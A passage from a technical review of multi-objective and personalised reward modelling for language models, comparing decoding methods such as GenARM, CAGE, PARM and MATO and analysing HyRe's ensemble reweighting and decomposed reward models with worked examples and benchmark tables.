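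That conclusion is too strong for systems that sample. If the language model writes all three responses equally often, then with β = 0.1 and equal weights, the target distribution gives the partial answer a probability of 23% and each of the others 38%. If the language model writes the partial answer 60% of the time, that answer remains the most likely, at 48%. Guided decoding also isn't limited to a fixed list of responses. When a user asked how to post tweets that look like the president's, GenARM with equal coefficients advised against doing so and suggested parody accounts instead.

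The problem also doesn't show up in average scores. Giving the full answer half the time and refusing the other half earns (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats the partial answer on both objectives. But each response is still either a dangerous answer or a refusal, and neither is balanced.

Other rules can select the partial answer. One is to choose the response whose lowest reward is highest. The partial answer's lowest reward is 0.45, while the lowest reward for each of the other two responses is 0. But this rule depends on each reward's zero point, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score would make the rule pick the dangerous answer, whose lowest reward would then be 1, but would not change how a weighted sum ranks the responses.

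### Common-agency decoding

In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (May 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues object to combining the objectives into one sum. Their method, CAGE, uses a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. The objectives correspond to the paying parties, and the language model corresponds to the agent.

At each step, CAGE takes the 50 most likely next tokens. For each objective j, it computes every token's reward q_j, the log-probability under that objective's reward model minus the log-probability under the language model. The objective's player then offers a payment between 0 and w_j·q_j on each token. The payments on a token add up to Y, and the language model's probabilities become proportional to π_base·exp(Y/τ), where τ has the same role as β. Each player's payoff is the expected value of w_j·q_j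 minus its expected payment, so it gains by paying less for tokens that the others already support. A solver repeatedly updates each player's payments while holding the others fixed, until the payments converge. CAGE then picks a token and repeats the process for the next one.

The result is closer to a weighted sum than the game suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that, with J objectives, the equilibrium maximises

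E_π[Σ w_j q_j] − Jτ·KL(π‖π_base) − J·c(π),

where c(π) is τ times the largest drop in any candidate's log-probability. The first two terms alone give the ordinary target distribution with β = Jτ. The third discourages the system from nearly ruling out any candidate. (Their proof that the equilibrium is unique uses the same expression without the factors of J, and the two versions have different solutions.)

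In either version, the separate rewards matter only through their weighted sum. If three equally likely tokens had the rewards (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1), CAGE still could not make the middle one the most likely, though it might keep more probability on that token than GenARM would.

The experiments use two measures that recur in this literature, hypervolume and mean inner product (MIP). For both, evaluators run a method at many settings of the weights and record its average rewards at each. Hypervolume treats these rewards as points on a plot and is the area (or volume, with three objectives) that the points cover, measured from a chosen reference point. For example, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) cover an area of 6 from the origin. MIP multiplies each weight by the matching reward, adds the products for each setting, and averages the sums across settings. Neither measure directly shows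 whether changing the weights has the effect a user expects, because a method that gave the same excellent response at every setting could score well on both.

On safety prompts with Alpaca-7B, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261, against 111 for GenARM and 114 for MOD, the best baseline. MOD fine-tunes a language model for each objective and mixes their token scores. Chen and colleagues describe the gain as over 200%, but 261 is 129% higher than 114.

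When the objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, CAGE's overall advantage over GenARM nearly disappeared, with CAGE at 7.26 and GenARM at 7.17. When only two objectives were active, CAGE did better than GenARM if one of them was helpfulness, and worse if they were harmlessness and humour. CAGE took 67 seconds per prompt, compared with 22 for GenARM.

It's also unclear whether the game caused the large gain on safety. CAGE measures rewards relative to the language model and applies them with τ = 0.1, while the GenARM baseline adds plain log-probabilities with coefficients that sum to 1. The baselines don't include a weighted sum of CAGE's own rewards at matching strength, which would be a useful control. The same reward models supplied the initial rewards and graded the results, so the gain may partly come from a stronger search exploiting errors in those models.

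### One reward model that takes the weights as input

GenARM needs another reward model for each objective. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them all with one autoregressive reward model that takes the user's weights as input. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large matrix θ₀ by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small matrix between them that depends on the weights w:

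θ(w) = θ₀ + s·B·M(w)·A,

where s is a constant. In the main experiments, M is 8 by 8. Half of its rows and columns form a block that is the same for everyone, and another block of the same size depends on w through a linear layer. Changing the weights therefore changes the reward model itself, at little cost.

In each training step, PARM draws random weights, computes the Bradley-Terry loss separately on each objective's labels and minimises Σ w_i·loss_i. This differs from adding up rewards. Suppose the helpfulness label favours one response, the harmlessness label favours the other, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that the first response is preferred, just as if 70% of annotators had chosen it. This holds whether the first response is slightly or vastly more helpful. PARM avoids much of the problem of rewards having different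 scales, but it also discards most of the information about how large each difference is.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's two blocks get in each other's way, because both extract features from the same text. UniARM extracts one set of features for all objectives and uses the weights only to rescale and shift them:

h̃ = (1 + γ)·h + η, entry by entry.

Here h is the list of shared features, and a small network computes γ and η from a weighted mix of embeddings of the objectives' written descriptions. UniARM also adds a loss on an overall label for each pair. This label comes from summing existing reward models' scores with the same weights, which brings back the dependence on scale.

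Three papers have compared these designs on safety prompts with Alpaca-7B. The table gives hypervolume, with MIP in brackets. The scales differ between papers, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 (1.40) | 68.5 (1.61) | – |
| MOD | 90.0 (2.15) | 88.7 (2.36) | 114.1 (0.513) |
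| GenARM, separate models | 99.3 (0.80) | 97.7 (1.78) | 110.7 (0.506) |
| PARM, one model | 113.4 (2.59) | 109.0 (2.75) | 102.6 (0.502) |
| UniARM, one model | – | **129.2 (3.58)** | – |
| CAGE, separate models | – | – | **261.3 (0.795)** |

PARM beats separately trained models in the first two columns and loses to them in the third. The same reversal appears when the reward models guide a 65-billion-parameter language model. PARM leads GenARM 121.7 to 114.8 in Lin and colleagues' test but trails it 222 to 262 in Chen and colleagues'. The new method comes first in each paper, so the order of the baselines is probably more trustworthy, but that order differs between the papers.

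Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's weakness to training its reward models separately, but their test setup could also explain it. They give GenARM coefficients that sum to 1, so the coefficient for harmlessness never exceeds 1, whereas GenARM's developers let it go up to 5. GenARM's low MIP and the bunching of its results in the plot would be expected if one reward were too weak for changes in its weight to have much effect. PARM was also trained for two passes over the data, and GenARM for one.

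In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, UniARM without the extra loss has a hypervolume of 123.5. The new design therefore accounts for about 15 of the 20 points UniARM gains over PARM, and the loss accounts for the rest. Xie and colleagues use open reward models both to label training data and to grade outputs, which may favour a method trained on more of those labels.

With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, a single model does better in both papers that propose one:

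| Test and method | Hypervolume | MIP | Seconds | Trained parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B reward models guiding a 7B model, 512 tokens | | | | |
| GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 | 48.4 | 4.59 |
| PARM | **82.1** | **1.42** | **39.0** | **1.53** |
| 7B reward models guiding a 13B model, 128 tokens | | | | |
| GenARM | 97.4 | 1.07 | 18.6 | 18.87 |
| PARM | 119.2 | 1.21 | **8.7** | **6.29** |
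| UniARM | **125.6** | **1.34** | **8.7** | **6.29** |

It is much clearer that a single reward model saves compute than that it improves quality. The savings are largest when the reward models are big relative to the language model, and they grow with the number of objectives. But adding an objective means retraining the single model, while GenARM only needs one more reward model.

High rewards on both objectives don't guarantee a sensible compromise, either. Lin and colleagues show how PARM, with the two objectives weighted equally, responds to a request for help with insurance fraud. The response first offers ways to reduce the risk of getting caught, then recommends making only accurate claims and seeking legal advice. They present it as both helpful and harmless, but it reads more like two different answers joined together.

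### Weights chosen from the prompt

Users may not know what weights they want. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for advice on a sensitive political topic, where few people could say how to weigh honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. One solution is to set the weights automatically based on the prompt.

ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt, is the best-known early design of this kind. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes its two training stages. The developers first froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, which needed only linear regression on a CPU. They then trained a small gating network that sets the weights. The complete model scored 89.0 on RewardBench with the older preference test sets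 included, close to the score of a reward model with 340 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as ArmoRM has.

The 19 outputs remain available, so a developer can bypass the gating network and set the weights directly. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) did this to create preference data for training from mixtures of objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety.

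*Preference Orchestrator* also predicts weights from the prompt, but its training targets come from scoring each preferred response with every reward model. A softmax converts the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. This approach assumes that a good response scores highest on whatever matters most for that prompt.

This method has a flaw if the reward models are ordinary Bradley-Terry models. If two models give scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 2 to every score from the second model changes none of its rankings, but the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The method therefore needs reward models with comparable zeros as well as comparable scales.

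### Doing without a reward model for each objective

If an objective is easy to describe in words, a system may not need a dedicated reward model for it. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single reward model that takes a description of the user's preferences as input. The model scores each candidate token as w_p·φ, where φ is a list of features of the token in context and w_p is a list of weights that the model predicts from the description. During decoding, PAD adds this score to the language model's log-probability for each of the most likely tokens.

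PAD is trained in two stages. The first holds w_p fixed and trains the backbone to produce general features. The second freezes the backbone and trains only the layer that predicts w_p. A theorem bounds the loss on a new preference by that preference's distance from the nearest one already covered, so PAD should generalise to preferences similar to those already covered.

The theorem assumes that the features can express the new preference, but the first stage learns them without distinguishing between preferences. Barreto and colleagues found similar features inadequate for adapting to new users.

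MATO, from Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), computes rewards from the language model itself, without a reward model. For each objective, it runs the language model with and without an instruction such as "use concise language". The reward for a token is β times the logarithm of its probability with the instruction divided by its probability without it. A token that the instruction makes twice as likely gets a reward of 0.69β.

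MATO also adjusts the user's weights as the response grows. If objective k has accumulated a reward of R_k so far, its new weight is

w_k ∝ w_k(initial) · exp(−R_k/τ).

With equal initial weights, accumulated rewards of 2 and 0, and τ = 2, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The objective with the lower reward gains influence, which pushes the response towards a balance that a fixed weighted sum can miss. A reward of zero here means that the instruction made the response no more or less likely. The system partly overrides the user's stated weights, but a larger τ keeps it closer to them.

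The main test used 945 queries with four equally weighted preferences each, and GPT-4o judged the responses. This table shows how often a response adequately met all four:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 43% | 34% | 21% |
| Preferences in the prompt | 70% | 66% | 31% |
| MATO | **75%** | **73%** | **39%** |

On the two larger models, most of the improvement comes from telling the language model what the user wants. MATO adds 5 to 8 points, but computes six sets of next-token probabilities at every step: one without preferences, one with all four, and one for each preference. Any system of weighted rewards should beat a prompt that states the user's preferences to justify its extra computation, but the tests of PARM, UniARM and CAGE on safety prompts don't include that baseline.

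Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, apply a similar idea to whole responses, which suits best-of-N. They score a response y by

(1 − λ)·log π(y|x) + λ·log π(y|x, preference),

leaving out an optional discount on later tokens. At λ = 1 this is the response's ordinary log-probability given the prompt and the preference, and a larger λ gives the preference more emphasis. Suppose one response has log-probabilities of −40 without the preference and −42 with it, and another has −50 and −44. The first wins at λ = 1, by −42 to −44. At λ = 2 the second wins, by −38 to −44, because the preference made it much more likely.

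Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier training-free methods on preference-following and role-play benchmarks. But λ sets the emphasis on the preference text as a whole, so a user who lists three preferences can't use it to rank them.

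## Inferring the weights from a few labelled comparisons

People who don't know what weights they want can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe) sets the weights from such choices. Lee and colleagues first posted the method in December 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. HyRe's heads all train on the same comparisons, so none represents a named quality that a user could weight directly.

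### How the heads are built

HyRe starts from a finished reward model and uses it as the backbone. Two small networks read the backbone's representation φ of a prompt and response. Each has one hidden layer of 128 units and 100 outputs, one for each head. Training adjusts one of the networks and leaves the other at its random initial values. The score from head k is

f_k(x,y) = t_k(φ) + v·p_k(φ),

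where t_k is output k of the trained network and p_k is output k of the frozen one, which the literature calls a prior network. The constant v, the prior scale, is 100 in the experiments on preferences.

When φ has 2,048 entries, each network has about 275,000 parameters, which accounts for the 550,000 that the 100 heads add. Nearly all of these are in the two hidden layers, which the heads share. Each head has 129 trained parameters of its own.

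The training loss is the sum of the heads' separate Bradley-Terry losses:

total loss = Σ_k loss(f_k).

The loss applies to each head separately, so each head has to fit the comparisons by itself. If the loss applied to the average score, one head's errors could cancel another's, and a head might be useless alone. Lee and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for 5,000 steps with 16 comparisons per step. They report that the extra heads add less than 1% to time and memory, because the backbone still processes each response only once.

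### What the frozen network does

The frozen network keeps the heads apart by giving each one a different starting point that training has to work around.

Suppose fitting the training data requires a score difference of 2 between two chat replies. If the frozen parts of two heads contribute 1.5 and −0.5, their trained parts learn to contribute 0.5 and 2.5, so both heads give 2. On an unfamiliar pair, the frozen parts might contribute −1 and 0.8, which the trained parts haven't learned to offset. If both trained parts contribute 0.6, the totals are −0.4 and 1.4, so the heads rank the pair in opposite orders.

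The idea of giving each ensemble member a different frozen function comes from reinforcement learning. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to explore places where they had never found a reward. An ordinary ensemble trained only on zeros may predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to look further. With the frozen functions, the members' predictions agree on observed data and can still differ elsewhere.

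For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure provably draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that weights models by how plausible they are given the data. But the proof requires random noise in each member's training labels and a penalty on large weights in the trained part. HyRe's preference heads all train on the same labels, without weight decay (the usual form of that penalty), so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

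If HyRe's heads were linear, the frozen parts could end up having no effect. With enough varied comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss has a single best linear head. Each trained part would become that head minus its own frozen part, so every total would be the same. HyRe's heads can stay different because 128 trained hidden units can't easily reproduce a random network and because training stops after 5,000 steps, but whether they do has to be tested empirically.

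Lee and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that directly rewards disagreement between the heads. In early experiments, this term often outweighed the training signal and produced heads that were diverse but inaccurate. Adjusting the prior scale was an easier way to control how much the heads differ.

### Learning about one pair from another

A few labels are useful only if a user's choice on one pair helps predict their choices on others. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit. A network gives each label a probability of 50%. That could be because people are split, in which case one person's answer does little to predict the next person's, or because everyone would give the same answer and the network hasn't learned which, in which case one answer settles the rest.

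An ensemble's average prediction can be 50% for two reasons. If every member gives 50%, a label favours none of them and the prediction stays at 50%. If half the members are sure an image shows a duck and half are sure it shows a rabbit, one label shows which half to trust. HyRe depends on this kind of disagreement between members. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for predictions about several inputs at once, found that frozen random networks were crucial for improving on plain ensembles.

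*Epistemic Neural Networks* also introduces the epinet, which HyRe can use in place of the 100 fixed heads. An epinet is a small network that takes φ and a list of random numbers z, called the epistemic index. The score is

f(x,z) = base(x) + v·frozen(x)·z + trained(x,z)·z,

where the dot products with z mix several outputs into one. Each draw of z gives another ensemble member, so developers can create as many as they like after training. HyRe's version uses ten numbers for z, so the frozen part of every member is a mixture of the same ten functions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet predicted groups of labels better than 100 separate networks did, with fewer parameters than two of them. For preferences, however, Lee and colleagues used the design with fixed heads.

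### The update

HyRe needs an adaptation set, a few pairs of responses on which the target user has marked the better one. The procedure is short:

1. Give every head a weight of 1/K, where K is the number of heads.
2. Get the user's label for a pair, which the system picks at random or by one of the criteria below.
3. Score both responses with every head, and add 1 to a head's error count L_k if it ranks them the wrong way round.
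4. Set the weights to w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_i exp(−L_i).
5. Repeat until the labels run out, then rank new responses by Σ_k w_k f_k.

Each error divides a head's weight by e, about 2.7, relative to a head that got the pair right. Three heads with 0, 2 and 4 errors get these weights:

| Errors | exp(−errors) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

With 100 heads, the best one rarely dominates like this. If one head makes no errors and the other 99 make two each, its weight is 1/(1 + 99 × 0.135), or about 0.07. To outweigh the rest combined, it would need each of them to make five errors, which means getting every pair wrong in a five-label adaptation set. More realistically, if each of the others independently misranks a fifth of the user's pairs, the perfect head reaches half the total weight after about 34 labels.

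With few labels, HyRe mostly moves weight from the worse heads in the ensemble to the better ones. This can still work well because the better heads' errors may partly cancel out.

The error count in step 3 ignores how far apart a head's two scores are, but the final ranking in step 5 depends on it. In the three-head example, suppose the best head favours the right response by 0.1, the second favours the wrong one by 1, and the third scores them equally. The combined difference is 0.87 × 0.1 − 0.12 × 1 ≈ −0.03, so the ensemble gets the pair wrong even though 87% of its weight is on a head that gets it right.

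### Choosing which pairs to label

A label on which all the heads agree changes nothing, so it makes sense to ask about pairs that divide them. Lee and colleagues tested two criteria for choosing the next pair from an unlabelled pool. One picks the pair with the highest entropy, where the weighted ensemble's prediction is closest to 50%. The other, called BALD, subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual heads:

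BALD = H(Σ_k w_k q_k) − Σ_k w_k H(q_k).

Here q_k is the probability head k gives to the first response being better, and H(q) is the entropy, which is highest at q = 0.5. Take two equally weighted heads. If both give 50%, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 nats, but BALD is 0 because either answer would leave their weights unchanged. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the entropy is again 0.69 nats, but BALD is 0.49.

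The method of choosing which pairs to label made little difference. On RewardBench, accuracy started at 84.4% with equal weights. Ten labels raised it to 87.3% with random pairs, 87.5% with entropy and 87.8% with BALD. With 40 labels, the figures were 88.8%, 89.8% and 89.0%, respectively. A single random label raised accuracy by about a point, while a single actively chosen one slightly lowered it.

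Active selection also means that the error counts estimate how often each head would be wrong for this user on contested pairs, whereas counts from random pairs would estimate how often it would be wrong overall. The best head on contested pairs may not be the best overall.

### Generalised Bayesian updating

Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible observation if a particular hypothesis were true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose a way to do without one. The analyst instead chooses a loss l(θ,x), which measures how badly hypothesis θ fits observation x. Beliefs are then about which θ has the lowest expected loss, and the update is

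new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × exp(−l(θ,x)).

HyRe's rule is a special case in which the hypotheses are the heads, the starting beliefs are equal and the loss is 1 for each error.

The main argument for the exponential is coherence, meaning that the final weights are the same whether the data arrive together or one at a time. Making weights proportional to 1/(1 + errors) fails this test. If one head is right on two pairs and another is wrong on both, processing the pairs together gives the second head a third of the first one's weight, but processing them one at a time halves its relative weight twice, leaving a quarter.

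More generally, if an update multiplies each weight by some function g of the loss, coherence requires g(a)·g(b) = g(a+b). The only decreasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, exp(−ηa) with η > 0.

Bissiri and colleagues reach the same form by another route. They choose the new weights to minimise

Σ_k w_k L_k + KL(w‖old weights),

and prove that, within a broad class of penalties for departing from the old weights, only the KL divergence is coherent. This is the same trade-off that produced the target distribution for decoding, with heads in place of responses and β = 1.

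However, coherence allows any positive η, and each value gives a different update, although Lee and colleagues describe theirs as the only rational one. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to set η, such as matching the resulting uncertainty to standard confidence intervals, but don't recommend one.

### An assumption of 27% label noise

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that an update of this kind does not always yield beliefs. They prove that it matches ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that is the same for every hypothesis. Otherwise, they argue, the result is a decision rule, and the analyst has to calibrate η.

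The test is to add up exp(−η·loss) over all possible observations and check whether the total is the same for every hypothesis. HyRe passes because the user can choose either response in a given pair, and each head is right about one choice and wrong about the other, so the total is 1 + e^(−1), or about 1.37, for every head.

HyRe's update is Bayesian updating under the assumption that one head is the true one and that each of the user's labels agrees with it with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. Under this assumption, the other 27% of labels are random mistakes, equally likely on easy and hard pairs. Error counting, which Lee and colleagues present as an alternative to likelihoods, amounts to a likelihood with a fixed error rate.

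Real users may be more or less consistent than that. More importantly, many users' preferences won't match any single head.

### What more labels can and cannot do

If the labels come from randomly drawn pairs, the weights eventually concentrate on the head with the lowest error rate, though this can take many labels. If two heads' error rates differ by 5 percentage points, the worse head typically has 61% of the better one's weight after ten labels and less than 1% after 100.

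A head can get most of the weight and still predict the user's preferences poorly, because the weights depend only on differences between error counts. Heads with 5, 7 and 9 errors on ten pairs get the same weights (0.87, 0.12 and 0.02) as heads with 0, 2 and 4 errors. In the first case, the head with weight 0.87 does no better than chance on the user's pairs. A developer can detect this by checking the error counts, although ten labels give only a rough estimate of a head's accuracy.

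Extra labels can make the ensemble worse for a user whose preferences lie between two heads. For example, a user might value thoroughness and friendliness equally when the heads are (2, 1) and (1, 2), as in the question about leaves. HyRe starts with equal weights, which rank every pair as this user would. If the user agrees with the first head on 55% of the pairs where the two heads disagree, then after 100 labels on such pairs, the first head has made ten fewer errors than the second and its weight is about 22,000 times as large. The ensemble then ranks pairs as the first head alone would, so it misranks 45% of the pairs where the heads disagree.

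This follows from the assumption that one head is true. HyRe estimates the probability that each head is the right one and weights the heads' scores by those probabilities, rather than searching for the mixture that best fits the labels. In the experiments, accuracy was still rising at 40 labels, so the problem may only appear with larger adaptation sets. But the best mixture can beat the best head on real data too. When Lee and colleagues used the test labels to find both for one two-billion-parameter ensemble, the mixture was 1.3 points more accurate.

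### Counting errors or using cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the Bradley-Terry loss that the heads were trained on, is the obvious alternative to counting errors. It takes the score difference into account, so a head loses more weight for preferring the wrong response by a wide margin than by a narrow one. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on three parts of RewardBench. DoNotAnswer has questions that a chatbot should decline, and the XSTest part has harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with error counts, then with cross-entropy.

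| Labels | DoNotAnswer | XSTest, should respond | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 88.9 |
| 1 | 60.8 / **62.5** | 85.8 / 85.8 | 90.0 / **92.5** |
| 5 | **69.1** / 62.6 | **89.3** / 87.4 | **94.0** / 93.2 |
| 10 | **71.3** / 62.3 | **90.3** / 87.5 | **95.2** / 93.2 |

Cross-entropy does at least as well as error counts with one label, but barely improves with more. With a single label, error counts can only divide the heads into two groups, while cross-entropy also uses the size of each score difference. With more labels, cross-entropy's lack of an upper limit becomes a problem. A head that gets one pair wrong by 10 points has a loss of about 10, which divides its weight by roughly 22,000. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weights quickly overfit to individual heads.

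The two losses reflect different assumptions about how often the user makes mistakes. Error counting sets the chance of a mistake at 27% for every pair. Cross-entropy calculates it from the head's score difference, so if a head scores one response 10 points higher, the user's chance of choosing the other is only 0.005%. That is reasonable only if the heads' confidence is justified. Raising the temperature would also soften cross-entropy's penalties, but this comparison doesn't show whether that would work as well as counting errors.

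The gain on DoNotAnswer was also uneven. With ten labels and error counting, results averaged 71.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

### Temperature

A temperature τ controls how sharply the weights respond to errors:

w_k ∝ exp(−L_k/τ).

The temperature τ is the inverse of η, so each temperature corresponds to an assumed rate of random mistakes in the labels, 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)). The table lists those rates alongside accuracies that Lee and colleagues report, averaged over parts of RewardBench.

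| τ | Implied label noise | 1 label | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | **92.9** | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92.8 | **93.1** | 93.5 |
| 1 | 27% | 92.7 | **93.1** | **93.7** |
| 2 | 38% | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| 10 | 48% | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.9 |

At very low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to the heads with the fewest errors so far, and extra labels add little. At high temperatures, the weights stay close to equal. The default of 1 is reasonable, but results for temperatures from 0.5 to 2 differ by at most about 0.2 points at every budget in the table, with confidence intervals of about ±0.3 points.

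This test can't show which temperature suits real users. RewardBench labels are fairly clean, but a person comparing two long answers on a phone may be much less consistent. In that case, it would be natural to raise the temperature.

### Other ways to set the weights

Lee and colleagues also compared HyRe with other ways of combining an ensemble. Equal weights gave 83.4% accuracy and a majority vote 83.7%. GEM, which finds weights by convex optimisation, reached 84.5% with 40 labels. HyRe reached 85.7% with 5 labels and 87.7% with 40. With access to the test labels, GEM reached 89.5%, so better weights existed, but 40 labels weren't enough for GEM to find them. HyRe's rule has no adjustable parameters once τ is set, which leaves less room for overfitting.

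The single model in this comparison was only 59.0% accurate. If it was one of the heads, its frozen random part probably still had a large effect on its scores. The average of 100 independent random parts is typically about a tenth the size of a single one, which would help explain why equal weights did so much better.

### Adaptation sets that mix tasks or people

Labels may come from more than one task. Lee and colleagues tested this by mixing mathematics and XSTest pairs in different proportions and measuring accuracy on each task separately.

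| Share of mathematics labels | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| 50% | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 85.9 |
| 100% | 99.7 | 84.2 |

HyRe reportedly recovers 97% of the possible gain even when only a tenth of the labels come from the target task. This holds for mathematics, where accuracy rises by 26.4 of a possible 27.2 points. When the mix is reversed and a tenth of the labels come from XSTest, accuracy on XSTest rises by 1.7 of a possible 4.1 points, or about 40%.

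The two tasks also hardly conflict, since a head can be good at both. Two people with opposite tastes who share an account are a harder case. If 14 of 20 labels come from one person and 6 from the other, and each has a perfectly matching head, the first person's head makes 6 errors and the second's makes 14. The first head then gets 99.97% of their combined weight, so the second person has almost no influence on the ranking despite giving 30% of the labels.

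Someone could also deliberately supply misleading labels to steer the weights towards harmful preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest filtering the adaptation data against known harmful content and limiting the kinds of feedback users can give. Auditing is fairly easy because a user's entire adaptation consists of a short list of labelled pairs and 100 weights. A developer can log both and recompute the weights from the pairs.

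## Ways of obtaining reward heads that stand for different preferences

HyRe's heads differ because each has its own frozen random function, and training doesn't tie those differences to differences between people. Several other methods use the preference data to find how people's preferences differ. Some need only pooled comparisons, with no record of who made each choice. Others need comparisons tagged with a user ID, which are scarcer but show which choices came from the same person.

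### Principal components of response differences

Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), from Luo and colleagues, use pooled comparisons and train no heads at all. For each comparison, they subtract the backbone's representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected).

Luo and colleagues do this for 550,000 comparisons and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting vectors z. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction v gives a linear head, v·φ. Because PCA leaves the sign of v arbitrary, they keep both v and −v. In their tests, they use the top 50 directions, which gives 100 heads.

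A new user labels a few pairs, and head i gets a weight proportional to exp(−L_i), where L_i is the head's average Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. HyRe uses the same formula, but its L_i is the head's number of errors, so its weights become more concentrated as labels accumulate. With an average, 500 labels give the same weights as five if each head's average loss is the same in both cases.

The two heads of each opposite pair partly cancel. Since log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u, the loss of −v minus the loss of v is exactly the average of v·z over the user's pairs. So v outweighs −v whenever the responses the user chose lie further along v, on average, than the ones they rejected. If the values of v·z are small, the difference between the two weights is roughly proportional to that average. The adapted head is then close to the user's mean chosen-minus-rejected vector, with everything outside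 the 50 directions removed. This is a crude estimate of the user's taste, but a much finer one would need more than five labels.

### Why the derivation does not favour the top directions

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for PCA. They centre the vectors z to have mean zero and look for the unit vector v that maximises the usual training objective, E[log σ(v·z)]. They set an approximate gradient to zero and find that v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ. PCA finds these eigenvectors.

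The approximation they use is 1 − σ(u) ≈ 1/2 + cu, and they leave the sign of c open. In fact c is −1/4, and the sign matters. The matching expansion of the objective is

log σ(u) ≈ −log 2 + u/2 − u²/8.

On centred data the average of u = v·z is zero, so the middle term vanishes, leaving

E[log σ(v·z)] ≈ −log 2 − vᵀΣv/8.

The quantity vᵀΣv is the variance of the data along v. Every eigenvector is a stationary point on the unit sphere, but the maximum is at the direction with the smallest variance and the minimum is at the top principal component. In the version with a penalty λ on the size of v, the paper's final equation becomes Σv = −8λv. A variance can't be negative, so the only solution is v = 0.

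A better approximation would not fix the argument, because log σ is concave and Jensen's inequality therefore implies that no linear head can score above −log 2, the score for guessing, on centred data. Centring subtracts the mean difference μ between chosen and rejected responses, which is the main thing a linear reward head learns from. Without centring, the approximate objective is v·μ/2 − vᵀSv/8, where S is the average of zzᵀ. If S is invertible and the length of v is free, the head that maximises it is 2S⁻¹μ, which favours directions where the chosen response is consistently ahead and discounts those where the differences are large but inconsistent.

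Suppose four comparisons have chosen-minus-rejected differences in length and accuracy of (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The chosen response is always more accurate, and it is longer half the time. Centring removes the constant difference in accuracy, leaving only the variation in length. PCA therefore puts length first and accuracy last, even though accuracy ranks all four pairs correctly and length ranks only two.

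PCA also makes very little use of the labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so S would be identical if every annotator had chosen at random. The labels affect the centred covariance only because μμᵀ is subtracted, which removes variation along the direction that annotators agree on. The top directions mostly describe how pairs of responses differ in the backbone's representation, and the new user's labels then determine the weight and sign of each difference.

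This suggests a different rationale for DRMs, which is that people can only disagree about qualities in which responses differ. In the example, the annotators as a group have no preference about length, but an individual might. The largest differences in a network's representation need not be ones that people care about, though, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. Luo and colleagues call the link to preference learning approximate, and support it with the finding that the first direction alone ranked benchmark pairs about as well as a trained head. But the backbones in that test were finished reward models, whose training had presumably already separated good responses from bad ones.

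### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

MiCRo, whose lower bound on the loss of a single reward model came up earlier, also starts from pooled comparisons, but it trains its heads to specialise. Shen and colleagues put K linear heads on a frozen backbone, along with a small router network that reads the prompt and gives each head a weight f_k(x). The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

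P(chosen preferred to rejected) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)),

and training minimises −log P. An added term rewards even weights, so that no head takes over.

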